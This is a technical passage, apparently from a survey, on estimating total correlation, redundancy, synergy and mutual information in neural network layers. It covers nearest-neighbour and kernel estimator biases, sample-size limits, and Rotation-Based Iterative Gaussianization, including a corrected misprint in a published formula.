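The total correlation T includes every kind of dependence among the units, even some that few people would call redundancy. Three copies of a fair bit are redundant in the everyday sense, since any one of them can replace the others. Two fair bits and their parity (1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1) also have a positive T, but their dependence, called synergy, appears only when all three are considered together.

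A second quantity, the dual total correlation, helps to separate the two:

DTC(R) = H(R) − ΣH(rᵢ|R₋ᵢ),

where R₋ᵢ stands for all units except the i-th. H(rᵢ|R₋ᵢ) is the uncertainty about unit i that remains when all the others are known. Subtracting these private parts from the joint entropy leaves the part that at least two units share. *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (2026) uses the same definition for continuous variables, with differential entropies.

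Rosas and colleagues define the O-information as Ω = T − DTC, the total correlation minus the dual total correlation. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates.

| Three binary units | T (bits) | DTC (bits) | Ω (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of a fair bit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two fair bits and their parity | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Two copies of a fair bit and an independent fair bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

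The last two layers have the same T, although only one of them contains a plain copy. For two units, T and DTC both equal the mutual information, so Ω is always zero. For n ≥ 3 binary units, Rosas and colleagues prove that Ω lies between 2 − n and n − 2, and that only parity and n copies of a fair bit reach these limits.

An Ω of zero is ambiguous, because redundancy and synergy can cancel. A layer made up of three copies of one bit and a separate parity triple has a T of 3 bits and an Ω of zero. Partial information decomposition is meant to avoid this by splitting the information that several units carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. But *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) reports that there is no agreed decomposition for an arbitrary number of variables, because some of the properties researchers want from a redundancy measure contradict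 one another.

In principle, an estimator of T is enough to compute the dual total correlation:

DTC(R) = (n−1)T(R) − ΣT(R₋ᵢ).

The formula uses n + 1 estimates of T. In a layer of 512 units, it multiplies any error in T(R) by 511, and the multiplied error carries into the result unless errors in the other estimates offset it.

### Redundancy about a label

T and Ω describe a layer without reference to any task. The redundancy-synergy index instead measures redundancy about a target Y, as the sum of what the units tell about Y individually minus what they tell together. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) notes that this index, like Ω, is positive for copies and negative for parity. Writing out the entropies shows how it relates to total correlation:

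ΣI(rᵢ;Y) − I(R;Y) = T(R) − T(R|Y).

T(R|Y) is the average total correlation among examples with the same label. The index therefore leaves out dependence that persists within a class, such as that between two units that both vary with the thickness of a handwritten digit's strokes, whichever digit it is.

In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues measured a ratio of the same two terms, ΣI(rᵢ;Y)/I(R;Y), in classifiers of handwritten digits. This ratio, which they call the average degree of redundancy, is roughly the number of single units that can each supply a typical piece of information about the label. The networks had five hidden layers, three of which had five units each so that their values could be compared directly. During training and analysis, the researchers randomly rounded every activation to one of the two nearest of eight levels, which keeps the information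 finite. They trained ten networks for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), reaching 99.89% accuracy on the 60,000 training images and 95.5% on test images. They computed the information on the training images, treating them as the complete population. This avoids sampling error, but the results describe only how the networks encode those images.

Redundancy about the label rose sharply in all three layers during the first epoch. It then settled in the first layer, but dipped and rose again in the two deeper layers. At the end of training, both deeper layers were more redundant than the first in every run, but neither was consistently more redundant than the other. The trends were similar with six or ten levels instead of eight.

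At 99.89% accuracy, I(R;Y) must be within about 0.02 bits of the label's entropy of 3.3 bits in every layer. Since the layers as a whole carry nearly the same information about the digit, the higher ratio in the deeper layers means that their individual units carry more. The ratio does not show that T is higher there, because T(R|Y) could be lower instead.

Gutknecht and his co-authors also measured how much information about the label each unit provides that no other unit in the layer provides. They summed this quantity, I(rᵢ;Y|R₋ᵢ), over the layer's units and divided the sum by I(R;Y). This ratio, the average degree of vulnerability, fell during training in every layer and every run. The units with the highest individual values tended to cause the largest loss of accuracy when set to zero, with a rank correlation of 0.72. In further networks, the researchers silenced one random unit of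 a layer at each training step, which cut that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and left accuracy almost unchanged. Removing one unit from such a layer then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. Redundancy about the label rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers, so a layer can become robust without many more of its units individually carrying information about the label.

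The same study applied both ratios to a network that compresses and reconstructs images of faces, with the input image as the target and up to 2,048 units per layer. With a bottleneck of 128 units, layers after the bottleneck were more redundant than layers of the same size before it. Vulnerability was practically zero in every layer. This was expected in the widest layers, because 2,047 units with eight levels each can almost certainly distinguish 100,000 training images.

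### Redundancy in self-supervised networks

Self-supervised networks learn without labels, typically by learning to give similar responses to two altered versions of the same image. Some methods also penalize redundancy among the units. Barlow Twins, for example, reduces the correlation between pairs of units. In *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024) asked whether also removing more complex dependence helps.

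One study measured three quantities in the 512-unit output of a standard image network, none of which is total correlation. The first is the average absolute correlation between pairs of units. The second is the share of a unit's variance that a linear regression can predict from the other units, and the third is the share that a small neural network can predict. If one unit is the scaled sum of many independent ones, each pairwise correlation is small, but a linear regression predicts the sum perfectly. If the units are two independent fair bits and their parity, a linear regression cannot predict any of them from the other two, but a neural network can. All three measures miss some dependence that total correlation includes. For example, two units that share a random amplitude but have independent random signs are dependent, yet neither helps to predict the value of the other.

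Zollikofer and colleagues then trained networks in which a predictor tried to reconstruct hidden units from the rest, while the main network tried to make this difficult. The accuracies are for a linear classifier that uses the resulting image representations:

| What the training penalizes | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise correlation (Barlow Twins) | 92.21 | 70.94 | 80.31 |
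| Linear prediction, solved exactly | 92.70 | 70.46 | 79.17 |
| Prediction by a one-layer network | 90.39 | 67.74 | 76.19 |
| Prediction by a three-layer network | 86.69 | 47.65 | 64.27 |
| No redundancy | 77.71 | 34.05 | 50.81 |

Penalizing some redundancy clearly helped, but penalizing nonlinear prediction did worse than penalizing pairwise correlation. This is only weak evidence that nonlinear redundancy is useful or harmless, because the nonlinear penalty did not work as intended. Networks trained against the deeper predictors ended up with more redundancy than those trained against the one-layer predictor.

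Among the networks trained with Barlow Twins or with the exact linear penalty, lower linear redundancy went with higher accuracy on all three datasets. Across different self-supervised methods, this relation held on ImageNet-100 but not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The methods that beat the exact linear penalty on a dataset also had less redundancy, which Zollikofer and colleagues take as a sign that good methods reduce redundancy even without an explicit penalty. But two of the four methods they list, Barlow Twins and VICReg, explicitly penalize correlation, so only BYOL and NNCLR support this conclusion.

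Bi and colleagues tested their idea that an intermediate level of redundancy is best on masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. They varied the strength of a redundancy penalty and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a linear classifier. Without the penalty, redundancy was 0.96 and accuracy was 35.6%. Accuracy peaked at 41.4%, at a redundancy of 0.51. With the strongest penalty, redundancy fell to 0.19 and accuracy to 39.6%. The evidence for a decline after the peak comes from a single setting, and they don't report how much results varied between runs.

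They also used spectral redundancy instead of total correlation. Spectral redundancy is high when a few directions contain most of the variance, and a rotation never changes it. For the two Gaussian units with correlation 0.9, it is 0.39 both before and after the 45-degree rotation that reduces T from 1.20 bits to zero.

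## Why estimates built on densities are biased in high dimensions

The worked examples so far used known distributions. With a trained network, a researcher usually has only samples, such as a layer's responses to N images. (N now means the number of samples, not the noise.) Entropy is the average of −log p, so the direct approach is to estimate the density p near each sample and average the negative logarithms. Histograms, kernel densities and nearest-neighbour methods all do this but estimate p differently.

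Information is a nonlinear function of the density, so even an unbiased estimate of the probabilities gives a biased estimate of entropy (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025, *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*). Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice. The fraction of heads is ½ on average, which is correct. But the estimated entropy is 0 bits if the two tosses agree and 1 bit if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit.

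### Histograms and the ceiling at log N

A histogram uses the same grid of cells as binning. If cell c contains n_c of the N samples, the plug-in estimate of the entropy is

Ĥ = −Σ (n_c/N) log₂(n_c/N).

Adding the logarithm of the cell volume to the plug-in entropy estimate gives an estimate of differential entropy, assuming the density is constant within each cell. The plug-in estimate is too low on average. When the number of samples N is much larger than the number of possible cells k, the shortfall is about (k−1)/(2N) nats, or 0.09 bits for 128 cells and 1,000 samples.

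With fewer samples than cells, the error is much larger. The estimate from N samples can be at most log₂ N, which it reaches when every sample falls in a different cell. Nothnagel and Geiger tested this on 1,000 samples of vectors with 1 to 20 independent bits. The estimate began to fall below the true entropy at seven or eight bits and then levelled off. For 20 fair bits, it can be at most 9.97 bits, although the true entropy is 20 bits.

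What this does to T and I depends on which entropies reach the ceiling:

| 1,000 samples of vectors of 20 fair, independent bits | True value (bits) | Plug-in estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one vector | 20 | 10.0 |
| Total correlation within one vector | 0 | 10.0 |
| Mutual information between two independent vectors | 0 | 10.0 |
| Mutual information between a vector and its copy | 20 | 10.0 |

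The entropy of each single bit is easy to estimate, so the estimates add up to almost exactly 20 bits. The estimated joint entropy reaches only about 10 bits, and the missing 10 bits are counted as total correlation. For mutual information, the estimates of both marginal entropies and the joint entropy level off at log₂ N, so the mutual information estimate is also log₂ N, whether the vectors are independent or identical.

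Real-valued units make the shortage of samples worse. Dividing each axis into ten bins in 27 dimensions, the size of Malo's sensor arrays, gives 10²⁷ cells, and a million samples can occupy at most one in 10²¹ of them. Abdelaleem and colleagues state that, in general, the number of samples N must be much larger than (A/a)ᴷ, where A is the range of each coordinate, a is the size of the density's smallest features and K is the number of coordinates. They report that many methods break down beyond about ten dimensions.

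Wider bins reduce the number of cells but hide dependence within them. Kraskov and colleagues therefore distinguish two errors. The first comes from replacing the true quantity with its binned version, and the second comes from replacing probabilities with observed frequencies. Binning acts on each unit separately, so the first error can only lower T, while the second raises it when samples are sparse. Adaptive bins that hold equal numbers of samples do much better than fixed ones, but both errors remain.

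### Kernel densities

A kernel estimator replaces each sample with a smooth bump, usually a Gaussian of width h, and averages the bumps:

p̂(r) = (1/N) Σⱼ K_h(r − r⁽ʲ⁾).

Here r⁽ʲ⁾ is the j-th sample and K_h is the bump. The method assumes that the density changes little over a distance h. With many samples, p̂ is the density of the response plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation h, so T computed from p̂ is too low. For the two Gaussian units with correlation 0.9, h = 0.5 gives T = 0.53 bits instead of the true 1.20 bits.

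Narrow bumps cause the opposite error. Kraskov and colleagues note that the estimate of I goes to zero as h grows and diverges as h shrinks. But with N distinct samples, it levels off at log N once the bumps stop overlapping. By the same calculation, the estimate of T for n units levels off at (n−1) log N, whatever the true value of T.

In many dimensions, the same bump can be too wide for one unit and too narrow for the whole layer. Take 27 independent Gaussian units with unit variance, a million samples and h = 0.5. Two samples typically lie about 7.3 apart, so almost all of the estimated density at a sample comes from its own bump. Averaging −log p̂ over the samples then gives a joint entropy of 19.9 nats, but the true value is 38.3. The marginal entropies are nearly right, so the estimated T is 18.7 nats instead of zero. Leaving out each sample's own bump makes the estimated density far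 too low at most samples, so the joint entropy is too high and T is negative.

### Nearest neighbours

The Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator adapts the width to the data. For each sample j, it measures the distance ρⱼ to the k-th nearest other sample. A ball of that radius has volume Vρⱼⁿ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and it should contain about k/(N−1) of the probability. If the density is constant inside the ball, then p(r⁽ʲ⁾) ≈ k / [(N−1)Vρⱼⁿ]. Berrett, Samworth and Yuan (2016), in *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances*, give the resulting estimator as

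Ĥ = (1/N) Σⱼ log[(N−1) V ρⱼⁿ / e^ψ(k)].

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large k. The formula uses e^ψ(k) instead of k because the probability inside the ball fluctuates, and the average of its logarithm is lower than the logarithm of its average. The only other approximation is that the density is constant inside the ball.

This approximation is poor in high dimensions because even the nearest neighbour is far away. Suppose a million samples fill a 27-dimensional cube evenly. A smaller cube that contains one sample on average has sides 60% as long as those of the whole cube. A real density is unlikely to be constant over such a region.

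Berrett and colleagues show that for smooth densities in three or more dimensions, the leading error is proportional to (k/N)^(2/n). In four or more dimensions, it generally shrinks no faster than the random error, which is proportional to 1/√N. Halving the leading error takes four times as many samples with four units, and about 11,600 times as many with 27. Berrett and colleagues remove the leading terms by taking a weighted average of the estimates for several values of k, which makes the estimator efficient in any dimension. But, roughly speaking, the proof requires the density to have more than n/2 derivatives, which means about 14 for 27 units.

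The error in the entropy estimate can have either sign. For smooth densities that fall to zero in every direction, the leading term of the error makes the estimate too low. But when units depend strongly on each other, the samples lie in a thin band, and the balls extend into the empty space around it. Spreading the probability over a whole ball then makes the estimated density too low and the estimated joint entropy too high, so the estimates of T and I are too low.

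### Subtraction magnifies the errors

T and I are differences between entropies and can be small compared with the entropies themselves. If H(X) and H(R) are 200 bits each and H(X,R) is 395 bits, I is 5 bits. An error of 1% is 2 bits in each of the first two entropies and 3.95 bits in the third. In the worst case, these errors add up to about 8 bits, so the estimate can be anywhere from −3 to 13 bits. If the errors are independent, with standard deviations of 1%, the estimate still has a standard deviation of 4.9 bits.

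Estimating T directly doesn't avoid this problem for mutual information, because the identity I = T([X,R]) − T(X) − T(R) also requires subtracting estimates. The problem also affects neural density models. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that the marginals of a learned joint density usually differ from the separately learned marginal densities, which biases the estimate.

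Kraskov and colleagues found a way to make much of the error cancel. With the same k throughout, the k-th neighbour is farther away in the joint space than along a single unit, so the separate entropy estimates average the density over different distances and have different errors. The estimator of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, known as KSG, keeps the distances the same instead. In the version for n units, it works as follows:

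1. For each sample, find its k nearest neighbours, taking the largest difference in any single unit as the distance.
2. Draw the smallest box, centered on the sample with sides parallel to the axes, that contains these neighbours.
3. For each unit i, count the other samples whose value on that unit alone falls within the box's side, and call this number mᵢ.
4. Average over all the samples:

T̂ = (n−1)ψ(N) + ψ(k) − (n−1)/k − avg[ψ(m₁) + … + ψ(mₙ)].

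The side lengths of the boxes appear in both the joint and the marginal entropies, so they cancel and leave only the counts. The method still assumes a constant density in each box. In simulations by Kraskov and colleagues, the systematic error disappeared for independent variables, but they had no proof that it always does. They recommend a k of 2 to 4 for most purposes, because a larger k reduces the random error but increases the systematic one. In gene-expression data, their estimate for one pair of variables was consistent with at least 1.1 nats when k was below 5, but fell to 0.7 nats at k = 50. A kernel estimate with a similar resolution gave 0.9 nats.

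An invertible change of either variable can greatly alter the estimate of I, even though the true value stays the same. KSG failed on one heavily skewed distribution but gave excellent results once Kraskov and colleagues took logarithms of both variables. They also advise adding noise of around 10⁻¹⁰ to data recorded with few digits, because identical values distort the neighbor counts.

Repeated estimates can agree closely and still be inaccurate. According to *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), a later proof bounds KSG's bias by roughly N^(−1/d) and its variance by roughly 1/N, where N is the number of samples and d is the total dimension of the two vectors. With d = 27, ten times as many samples reduce the bound on the standard deviation by 68%, but the bound on the bias by only 8%.

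### Strong dependence needs exponentially many samples

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that KSG also has a ceiling. The box around a sample contains k neighbours, so every count mᵢ is at least k. Putting mᵢ = k into the formula gives the largest possible estimate, which is at most

(n−1) [ln(N−1) + (k−1)/k] nats.

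N must therefore be at least of order exp[(T−ε)/(n−1)] for the estimate to come within ε of the true value. A similar result holds for the simpler estimator that computes each entropy separately from neighbour distances.

Their example with two variables shows why. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y be X plus uniform noise between 0 and η. For small η, the mutual information I is about ln(1/η). The N samples lie in a band of width η, and neighbours along the band are about 1/N apart. The distances between neighbours reflect the width of the band only when 1/N is smaller than η, so N must exceed 1/η, which is about e^I. If η is one millionth, I is about 13.8 nats and the estimator needs more than a million samples.

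For a layer of n units, the exponent is T divided by n−1, so a large T alone does not make estimation infeasible. With 27 units, 1,000 samples and k = 1, the estimate cannot exceed about 180 nats. For mutual information between two whole vectors, n−1 is 1 regardless of the vectors' widths. With 10,000 images and k = 1, the KSG estimate of the mutual information between an input and a layer therefore cannot exceed 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits.

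Staying below the ceiling is necessary for an accurate estimate but does not guarantee one. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the number of samples needed grew at the predicted exponential rate but was well above the theoretical minimum. For a linear relationship in five dimensions, KSG had not converged after 100,000 samples. A corrected version, which replaces the box with a smaller one rotated to fit the neighbours, needed only 100. It assumes that the samples in each neighbourhood lie roughly along a straight line or flat surface, and it converged more slowly on a quadratic relationship. A follow-up method, in *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015), fits a Gaussian around each point instead of assuming constant density.

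### The limit on guaranteed lower bounds

The ceilings above apply to particular estimators, but McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* a limit for any method that guarantees a lower bound on I. Suppose a procedure computes a number B from N samples and, for every possible distribution, B is at most the true I with probability at least 99%. Then for any distribution and at least 50 samples, B is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%, however large I is.

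They first prove a simpler result for the divergence D(p‖q), with p known and N samples from q. Mix a little of p into q, to form

q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.

Since q̃ is at least p/N everywhere, D(p‖q̃) is at most ln N. But N samples from q̃ have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from the p part, and they are then distributed exactly like samples from q. A procedure that often gave a lower bound above ln N on samples from q would therefore also give one too often on samples from q̃, where the bound would be false. A valid lower bound can thus rarely exceed ln N, however large D(p‖q) is. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for the case where both p and q are known only from samples.

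The proof for mutual information applies this idea to entropy. Take a distribution with a huge number of rare outcomes, and move their probability onto a smaller set whose size is proportional to N². With N samples, a rare outcome will probably not occur twice under either distribution, so the pattern of repetitions cannot be used to tell the two apart. The second distribution's entropy is at most 2 ln N plus a constant, so a guaranteed lower bound on entropy can rarely exceed that. The same limit applies to mutual information between discrete variables, which never exceeds the entropy of either one. It also applies to continuous variables, because fine enough binning approximates their mutual information.

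For 500,000 samples, ln N is 13.1 nats and 2 ln N + 5 is 31.2 nats. A researcher would need at least about 4 × 10²⁰ samples to guarantee that I is at least 100 nats. No method can therefore certify a large I from data alone, whether it uses bins, neighbours or neural networks.

The theorem does not rule out accurate estimates of a large I. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating I as the difference between two entropies, with each entropy estimated by the average code length that a fitted probability model achieves. For a fixed model with bounded code lengths, the sampling error of that average shrinks as 1/√N. The average code length is an upper bound on the entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on I. On 128 pairs of correlated Gaussian variables sharing 106.3 nats in total, this method gave 104.2 nats. They trained it for 3,000 steps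 with 128 samples each and chose its settings using the true answer, so the test shows that an accurate estimate is possible but doesn't show that a researcher would know when to trust one.

The limit also doesn't apply to the total correlation T of many units. Suppose 1,000 binary units are either all 0 or all 1 in each of 1,000 samples, with the two patterns about equally common. With 99% confidence, all other patterns together have a probability below 0.5%, so the joint entropy is at most about 6 bits. The marginal entropies add up to nearly 1,000 bits, so T is more than 900 bits, even though log₂ N is only about 10. The mutual information between any two halves of this layer is about 1 bit.

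Finally, the proof requires the guarantee to hold for every distribution, including the artificial ones constructed for the proof. An estimator that excludes some distributions in advance can avoid the limit, but its estimates are only reliable to the extent that this assumption holds. For example, if the units are jointly Gaussian, we only have to estimate their covariance matrix. Abdelaleem and colleagues assume instead that a few hidden variables account for all the dependence between two vectors. The number of samples needed then depends on the number of hidden variables, and they report reliable estimates for vectors of 500 coordinates from as few as 256 samples. Laparra and colleagues avoid estimating the joint density. They transform the data until the units are independent and add up the changes in T, each of which requires only one-dimensional entropies.

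## Gaussianization: reducing the problem to one-dimensional estimates

A Gaussianization is an invertible transform that turns a layer's response into a vector of independent standard Gaussian units. Such a vector has zero total correlation (T), so the total reduction in T during the transform equals the T of the original response. The new coordinates don't need to be interpretable, because only the change in T matters.

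### Any route to independent Gaussians gives T

Let G be a smooth Gaussianization of a layer R with n units. The formula for the change in T across an invertible layer applies to G as if it were one more layer of the network. Its output has a T of zero and n marginal entropies of ½ log(2πe) each, so

T(R) = ΣH(rᵢ) − (n/2) log(2πe) + E[log|det J(R)|],

where J is the Jacobian of G. The marginal entropies are easy to estimate. The last term is the expensive one, because J is an n by n matrix that differs from one response to the next. For a layer of 512 units, each image needs 262,144 slopes and a determinant, and the result then has to be averaged over the dataset. Laparra and colleagues describe this average as slow and prone to estimation errors. The alternative is to use G to estimate the density and then integrate it, but errors in the density can accumulate in the integral.

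*Information Theory in Density Destructors* (Johnson, Laparra and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to a wider family of transforms. A density destructor, a term Inouye and Ravikumar introduced in 2018, is an invertible, differentiable transform that maps structured data to a distribution without structure, usually a Gaussian or a uniform one. Learned normalizing flows belong to the same family. Most people use the inverse of such a transform to turn random noise into new samples that resemble the data, but the forward transform also gives T through the formula above. If the components of the output are not quite independent, T(R) is the change in T plus the T that remains in the output.

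### From projection pursuit to arbitrary rotations

The idea of reaching a Gaussian through many one-dimensional operations comes from projection pursuit, which searches for the direction in which the data are least Gaussian, Gaussianizes the data along it, and repeats. Chen and Gopinath (2000) replaced the single direction with independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for a set of directions along which the data are as independent as possible. They then Gaussianized each component, modeling its distribution as a mixture of Gaussians, and repeated both steps. *Gaussianizing the Earth* (Johnson, Laparra and colleagues, 2020) reports that this procedure converges to a multivariate Gaussian. Each round still requires a search over directions in many dimensions, which is slow and sometimes fails.

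Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo (2011), in *Iterative Gaussianization*, showed that the search is unnecessary. Their method, Rotation-Based Iterative Gaussianization (RBIG), Gaussianizes every unit first and then applies almost any rotation. It works because the divergence of a vector Z from the standard Gaussian splits into two parts that are never negative:

D(p(z) ‖ standard Gaussian) = T(Z) + M(Z).

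M(Z) is the sum of each unit's divergence from a standard Gaussian. Gaussianizing each unit sets M to zero and leaves T unchanged, so the total divergence falls by M. A rotation cannot change the total divergence, because the standard Gaussian is rotationally invariant, but it can convert some of T into M, which the next round of one-dimensional Gaussianizations removes.

The two Gaussian units with unit variance and correlation 0.9 are each already standard Gaussian, so M is zero and T is the whole divergence of 1.20 bits. Rotating them by 30 degrees lowers T to 0.52 bits and raises M to 0.67 bits. Rescaling the rotated units to unit variance returns M to zero.

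### The algorithm

RBIG starts from N responses of a layer with n units and repeats these operations:

1. For each unit, estimate the cumulative distribution F, which gives the fraction of responses at or below any value. This only requires sorting the N values.
2. Replace each value r with u = F(r), which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
3. Replace u with z = Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. A response at the unit's median becomes 0, and one at its 84th percentile becomes about 1.
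4. Multiply the vector of Gaussianized units by a rotation matrix.
5. Estimate the entropy of each rotated unit and add the T that this step removed to a running total.
6. Go back to the first operation with the rotated units, unless the stopping rule applies.

The papers call one pass of RBIG a layer because, like a layer of a neural network, it consists of a linear map and a unit-by-unit nonlinearity. Here we call it a "step" to avoid confusion with the layers of the network under study.

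The map in operations 2 and 3 is invertible only if the unit's values have no gaps. Values that occur with positive probability are a more serious problem for neural networks. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for 40% of the images, its cumulative distribution jumps by 0.4 at zero, and all of those images get the same z. No function of the unit's output alone can spread them out into a Gaussian. Adding continuous noise to the output removes the problem.

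The rotation can be random or come from principal component analysis (PCA), which turns the axes so that the units become uncorrelated. Independent component analysis (ICA) also works and removes the most T per step, but it takes far longer to compute. A single PCA step is enough for Gaussian units that have each been distorted separately by a function, such as the exponentials of two correlated Gaussian units, because operations 1 to 3 undo the distortion before the rotation.

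PCA fails in one case, when the units depend on each other but each is a standard Gaussian and no two are correlated. The covariance matrix is then the identity, so PCA gives no rotation to apply. For example, suppose three standard Gaussian units have independent magnitudes, and the sign of the third is the product of the signs of the other two. Any two of them are independent, but T is 1 bit. A random rotation would almost always mix all three units into new ones that are not Gaussian, which would remove some of T.

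Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo never encountered this situation in real data. Sampling error probably helps, because the covariance of a finite sample is never exactly the identity, and PCA then picks directions close to random. They still recommend a few random rotations as a check when PCA appears to have finished. Their convergence argument for random rotations uses the Cramér-Wold theorem, by which the distributions of a vector's projections onto all directions determine its joint distribution, so if every projection is a standard Gaussian, the vector is too.

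The stopping rule varies between implementations. According to RBIG's *API Reference*, the current Python toolbox tracks a measure of total correlation and stops once this measure changes by less than 10⁻⁵ nats for ten steps in a row, or after 100 steps. An optional setting adjusts the tolerance to the sample size, with 0.0145 nats for 10,000 samples and 0.0014 nats for a million. In the RBIG walk-through, the loop stopped after 27 steps on 2,000 points scattered around a sine curve. Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo observed that the transform generalizes badly to new data unless they stop it early.

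### What one step removes

Let Z be the vector before a step, Ψ(Z) the vector after the one-dimensional Gaussianizations, and Z′ the vector after the rotation. The lemma in the 2020 preprint by Laparra and colleagues is

T(Z) − T(Z′) = (n/2) log(2πe) − ΣH(z′ᵢ).

The proof uses only properties of T from earlier sections:

1. Ψ acts on each unit separately and is invertible, so T(Z) = T(Ψ(Z)).
2. Every unit of Ψ(Z) is a standard Gaussian with entropy ½ log(2πe), so T(Ψ(Z)) = (n/2) log(2πe) − H(Ψ(Z)).
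3. A rotation preserves volume, so H(Z′) = H(Ψ(Z)) and T(Z′) = ΣH(z′ᵢ) − H(Ψ(Z)).
4. Subtracting the third line from the second cancels the joint entropy H(Ψ(Z)), which is the one quantity that is hard to estimate.

Only a known constant and n entropies of single variables remain. Laparra, Johnson and colleagues call this the multivariate-to-univariate property in *Estimating Information Theoretic Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (2025), the journal version of the preprint.

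A rotation keeps the sum of the variances at n. For units with mean zero whose variances add up to n, the right side of the lemma equals M(Z′), the sum of the new units' divergences from a standard Gaussian, so it is never negative. Each step therefore reduces T by M(Z′), which is zero only if every unit is still standard Gaussian after the rotation.

The matrix has to be a pure rotation. Some versions of PCA also divide each new unit by its standard deviation, which is known as whitening. The RBIG walk-through does this in its single-step demonstration. Whitening leaves T unchanged but alters the marginal entropies. In the example with correlation 0.9, both whitened units are standard Gaussians, so the lemma would give a reduction in T of zero instead of 1.20 bits. The toolbox's full model uses PCA without whitening.

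### The pair with correlation 0.9, step by step

For two Gaussian units with unit variance and correlation ρ, a rotation by an angle θ gives units with variances 1 + ρ sin 2θ and 1 − ρ sin 2θ. Putting their entropies into the lemma gives

T removed = −½ log₂(1 − ρ² sin² 2θ).

At 45 degrees, sin 2θ is 1 and the step removes −½ log₂ 0.19 = 1.20 bits, which is all of T. PCA would choose this angle, because the principal components of two correlated units with equal variances lie at 45 degrees. The step removes nothing at 0 degrees, where the rotation leaves the units unchanged, or at 90 degrees, where it swaps them and flips the sign of one.

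At 30 degrees, the variances are 1.779 and 0.221 and the step removes 0.67 bits. The new units have a covariance of 0.45, which is a correlation of 0.72 after rescaling, and so 0.52 bits remain. Repeating the same rotation gives:

| Step | Correlation before the step | T removed (bits) | T left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
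| 4 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A badly chosen rotation therefore adds steps but doesn't change the total. Every extra step requires n more entropy estimates, each with its own error.

### Adding up the steps, and a misprint

Call the vectors Z₀ = R, Z₁, …, Z_L, where L is the number of steps. When the lemma is added up over all the steps, each intermediate T appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

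T(R) = (L·n/2) log(2πe) − ΣₛΣᵢ H(zₛ,ᵢ) + T(Z_L).

The outer sum runs over the steps s = 1, …, L. The last term is the T of the final vector, which is close to zero if the loop has converged.

In the 2020 preprint, Laparra and colleagues print this result with L − 1 (N − 1 in their notation) in place of L, although their sum of entropies covers all L steps. Rodríguez and colleagues repeat that formula in 2026. *Gaussianizing the Earth*, by Johnson and colleagues, puts the constant inside the sum over steps, which gives the correct factor L.

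The example with correlation 0.9 shows which version is right. After a single 45-degree step, the marginal entropies add up to 2.896 bits, whereas (n/2) log₂(2πe) is 4.094 bits for two units.

| Number of steps | Sum of marginal entropies over all steps (bits) | T with the factor L (bits) | T with the factor L − 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.896 | 4.094 − 2.896 = 1.198 | 0 − 2.896 = −2.896 |
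| 2 | 2.896 + 4.094 = 6.990 | 8.188 − 6.990 = 1.198 | 4.094 − 6.990 = −2.896 |

The second step in the table only rescales the units to unit variance, so it removes no total correlation. The printed formula gives a negative T in both rows, but total correlation cannot be negative. Its result is too low by (n/2) log₂(2πe) for any number of steps, which is 55 bits for 27 units and 524 bits for 256 units.

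The factor L − 1 would be correct if the sum of entropies also stopped one step earlier, but the preprint drops the last step's constant and keeps its entropies. After convergence, the units of Z_L are standard Gaussians, so these two terms are equal and can be dropped together. The general formula with the average log-Jacobian gives this shorter version when G is a run of RBIG.

The error seems to be only in the printed formula. In *information theory*, a notebook for an older version of the toolbox, RBIG estimated the T of ten correlated Gaussian variables at 9.94 nats, and the true value was 9.93. Without the constant, the estimate would have been 14.2 nats lower and therefore negative.

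The current toolbox has a different problem. Its total-correlation routine subtracts the joint entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance from the sum of the marginal entropies, and the method that reports the T removed by a run takes the difference between the first and last of these values. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, so the routine underestimates T for every other distribution. The expected output is about −0.51 bits for two independent uniform units, whose true T is zero, and zero for the three Gaussian units with linked signs, whose true T is 1 bit. A researcher can instead get T by subtracting the fitted model's joint entropy from the sum of the marginal entropies. The toolbox calculates that joint entropy from the average log-Jacobian, which takes little computation for RBIG because the rotations contribute nothing and the one-dimensional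 maps contribute only the logarithms of their slopes.

### From total correlation to mutual information

The identity I(X;R) = T([X,R]) − T(X) − T(R) lets us estimate mutual information from three estimates of total correlation, T, but in wide layers the subtraction magnifies their errors.

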